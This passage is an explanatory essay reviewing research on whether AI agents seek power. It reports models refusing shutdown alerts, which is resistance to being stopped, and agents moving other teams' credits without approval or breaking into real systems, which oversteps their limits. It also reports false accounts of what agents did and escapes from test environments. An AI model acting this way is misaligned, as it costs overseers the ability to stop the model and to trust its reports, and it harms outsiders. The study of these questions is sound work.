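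If models have a survival drive, they should seek power more often when threatened with termination. In one set of instructions, the models were told that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 percent of their tests. The rate of power-seeking was 1 percent under that threat and 2 percent without it. Task difficulty made more difference. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of the tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, but only 1 percent of those that took five or fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to fix earlier failures, and openly gave its pass rate as the reason.

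Azarm and colleagues separately counted refusals to stop. Partway through some runs, they sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Both treated the alert as a possible trick, which is understandable because it arrived as an ordinary user message. But an operator with a real emergency would still have been unable to stop the model, whatever its reason for refusing.

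### When a shortcut is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave models a reason to acquire more than they had, which the chores in SysAdmin mostly did not. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running although its team is short of credits. It can ask for more through the official channel or move credits out of another team's account without the required approval. Other tasks offer ways to use a more privileged account or to interfere with a scheduled shutdown.

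Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. The experiment changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9 percent |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9 percent |
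| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 6.7 percent |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1 percent |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5 percent |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6 percent |

The models had permission in both the fourth and fifth rows, but they almost never took the shortcut when it no longer helped with the task. Omohundro and Bostrom would predict this, because the models took other teams' credits only as a means to complete the task.

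The last row supports the prediction much less. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken the shortcut every time it could find one. These agents took it in fewer than one run in five, so in most runs something else, such as a rule, a habit or a lack of skill, stopped them. When GPT-5.5 found the official route blocked in the credits task, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

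In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and a blocked route, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. For example, one called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't take this as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against the users.

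In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) investigated how far AI misbehaviour in general depends on strategic reasons. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can bury a message recommending its own replacement. The researchers varied twelve features of these settings independently. Six were strategic, meaning that the instrumental convergence thesis suggests they should matter. These included whether the AI faces a threat and whether misbehaving would achieve anything.

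The strategic features and the six "non-strategic" ones explained the behaviour about equally well. Strategic features did not gain influence overall as models became more capable, though there was some evidence that better models respond more to a conflict between their goals and those of humans. These results are slightly weaker evidence against the thesis than they seem, because the non-strategic features include explicit instructions not to misbehave, which an agent might have good strategic reasons to follow.

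### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

If the drives come from pursuing goals, training that rewards results should strengthen them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released saved copies from many stages of its training. In the last stage, the model received rewards for answers a program could check, for example in mathematics and coding.

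Sixteen of these copies answered the same 76 questions from InstrumentalEval, a test that covers evading shutdown, self-copying, hacking and three kinds of deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning of that sort.

| Stage of training | Answers flagged, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 | 25.0 percent |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 | 38.2 percent |
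| 200 steps into the final stage | 35 | 46.1 percent |
| 800 steps into the final stage | 17 | 22.4 percent |
| Finished model | 9 | 11.8 percent |

The rate rose at first and then fell well below its starting level. Between the first row and the last, 13 answers stopped showing such reasoning and 3 began to. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also ended lower than it started, at 22.4 percent compared with 35.5 percent.

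The peak is less certain than the fall. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 percent of answers on average, but on only 55 percent at step 200. Two judges who each flagged a random half of the answers would agree on 50 percent. Agreement reached 88 percent for the finished model, but two judges who each flagged a random 12 percent would already agree on 79 percent.

The test also measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, without giving it a computer to copy itself to. Rewards for solving mathematics problems are a mild version of the pressure that worries Omohundro's followers, because a model gains nothing on a short problem by gathering resources for later. The study is good evidence against the simple idea that any training on results makes such behaviour more common, but it helps little in predicting what months of training on long projects in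 the real world would do.

### What a test can mistake for a drive

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", the researchers, who adored her, took it for a new compound word. Years later, Herb Terrace went through his recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same habits in work on AI, including vivid anecdotes, missing control conditions and a readiness to describe outputs in terms of wishes and beliefs.

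Role-play and ambiguous instructions can make experimental results misleading. Some experiments tell a model to reach its goal "at all costs", then give it an opportunity to act unethically. A model that does so may be playing the role the prompt implies. In one well-known test, models working through mathematics problems sometimes disabled a command that would have shut them down. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, later analysis attributed much of this to unclear instructions about which order took priority.

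Järviniemi and colleagues describe a subtler error that they nearly made. The first versions of their tests typically produced no bad behaviour, so they had to adjust the settings until some appeared. When researchers choose a setting's wording because it produces a high rate of bad behaviour, almost any change to that wording will probably lower the rate. If they then remove a threat to the AI from the setting and see less bad behaviour, they may wrongly conclude that the threat was the cause. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their settings on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

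Tests can also make an AI seem safer than it is. A schemer would behave well in them, like Bostrom's AI that cooperates only while doing so brings it more decimals of pi. Its record would be as clean as a harmless AI's, so the record would hardly help tell them apart. Current models rarely show such reasoning openly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the model clearly suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, though they couldn't detect unstated suspicions. The low rates are therefore fairly reassuring about today's models but much less so about a superintelligence.

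### Agents that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from the summer of 2026 in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had found a fourth case, which its first search had missed, and no others in 481 million transcripts. Few of those transcripts can have offered a way into a real system, so the count does not measure how often a model would use such an opportunity. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models,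 to investigate the incidents.

These cases are mainly examples of persistence at a task, because the models had been assigned to break into systems and were wrong about whose systems they were. The cases are weak evidence of disregard for outsiders, since a model that believes it is in a simulation doesn't think any outsiders are involved. They also don't show a drive to accumulate resources.

In a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. This makes its actions harder to excuse, and so stronger evidence that a model will overstep its permission while pursuing a task, though they still don't show that the model wanted anything beyond the task.

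There are also reports that an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during its training. If they are accurate, this would be the incident most like resource acquisition in Omohundro's sense. How well it supported the argument would depend heavily on whether the agent had some use for the proceeds or had merely reproduced a kind of program common on the internet.

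On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, an incident Anthropic mentions in its July post. These models got past a barrier, whereas the Claude models had found access that someone left open by mistake. The OpenAI incident is therefore stronger evidence of persistence, but it does not show what goal the access served.

The Claude and OpenAI incidents go further than the failures Thorstad discusses, since the agents were capable general-purpose systems and, in the Claude cases, the organisations they broke into were real. They support the claim that a capable agent pursuing a task may cross boundaries that aren't part of its goal. But they happened during tests, and passing a test is a satiable goal, so they give much less reason to think that such an agent would go on to seek resources as vast as the oceans.
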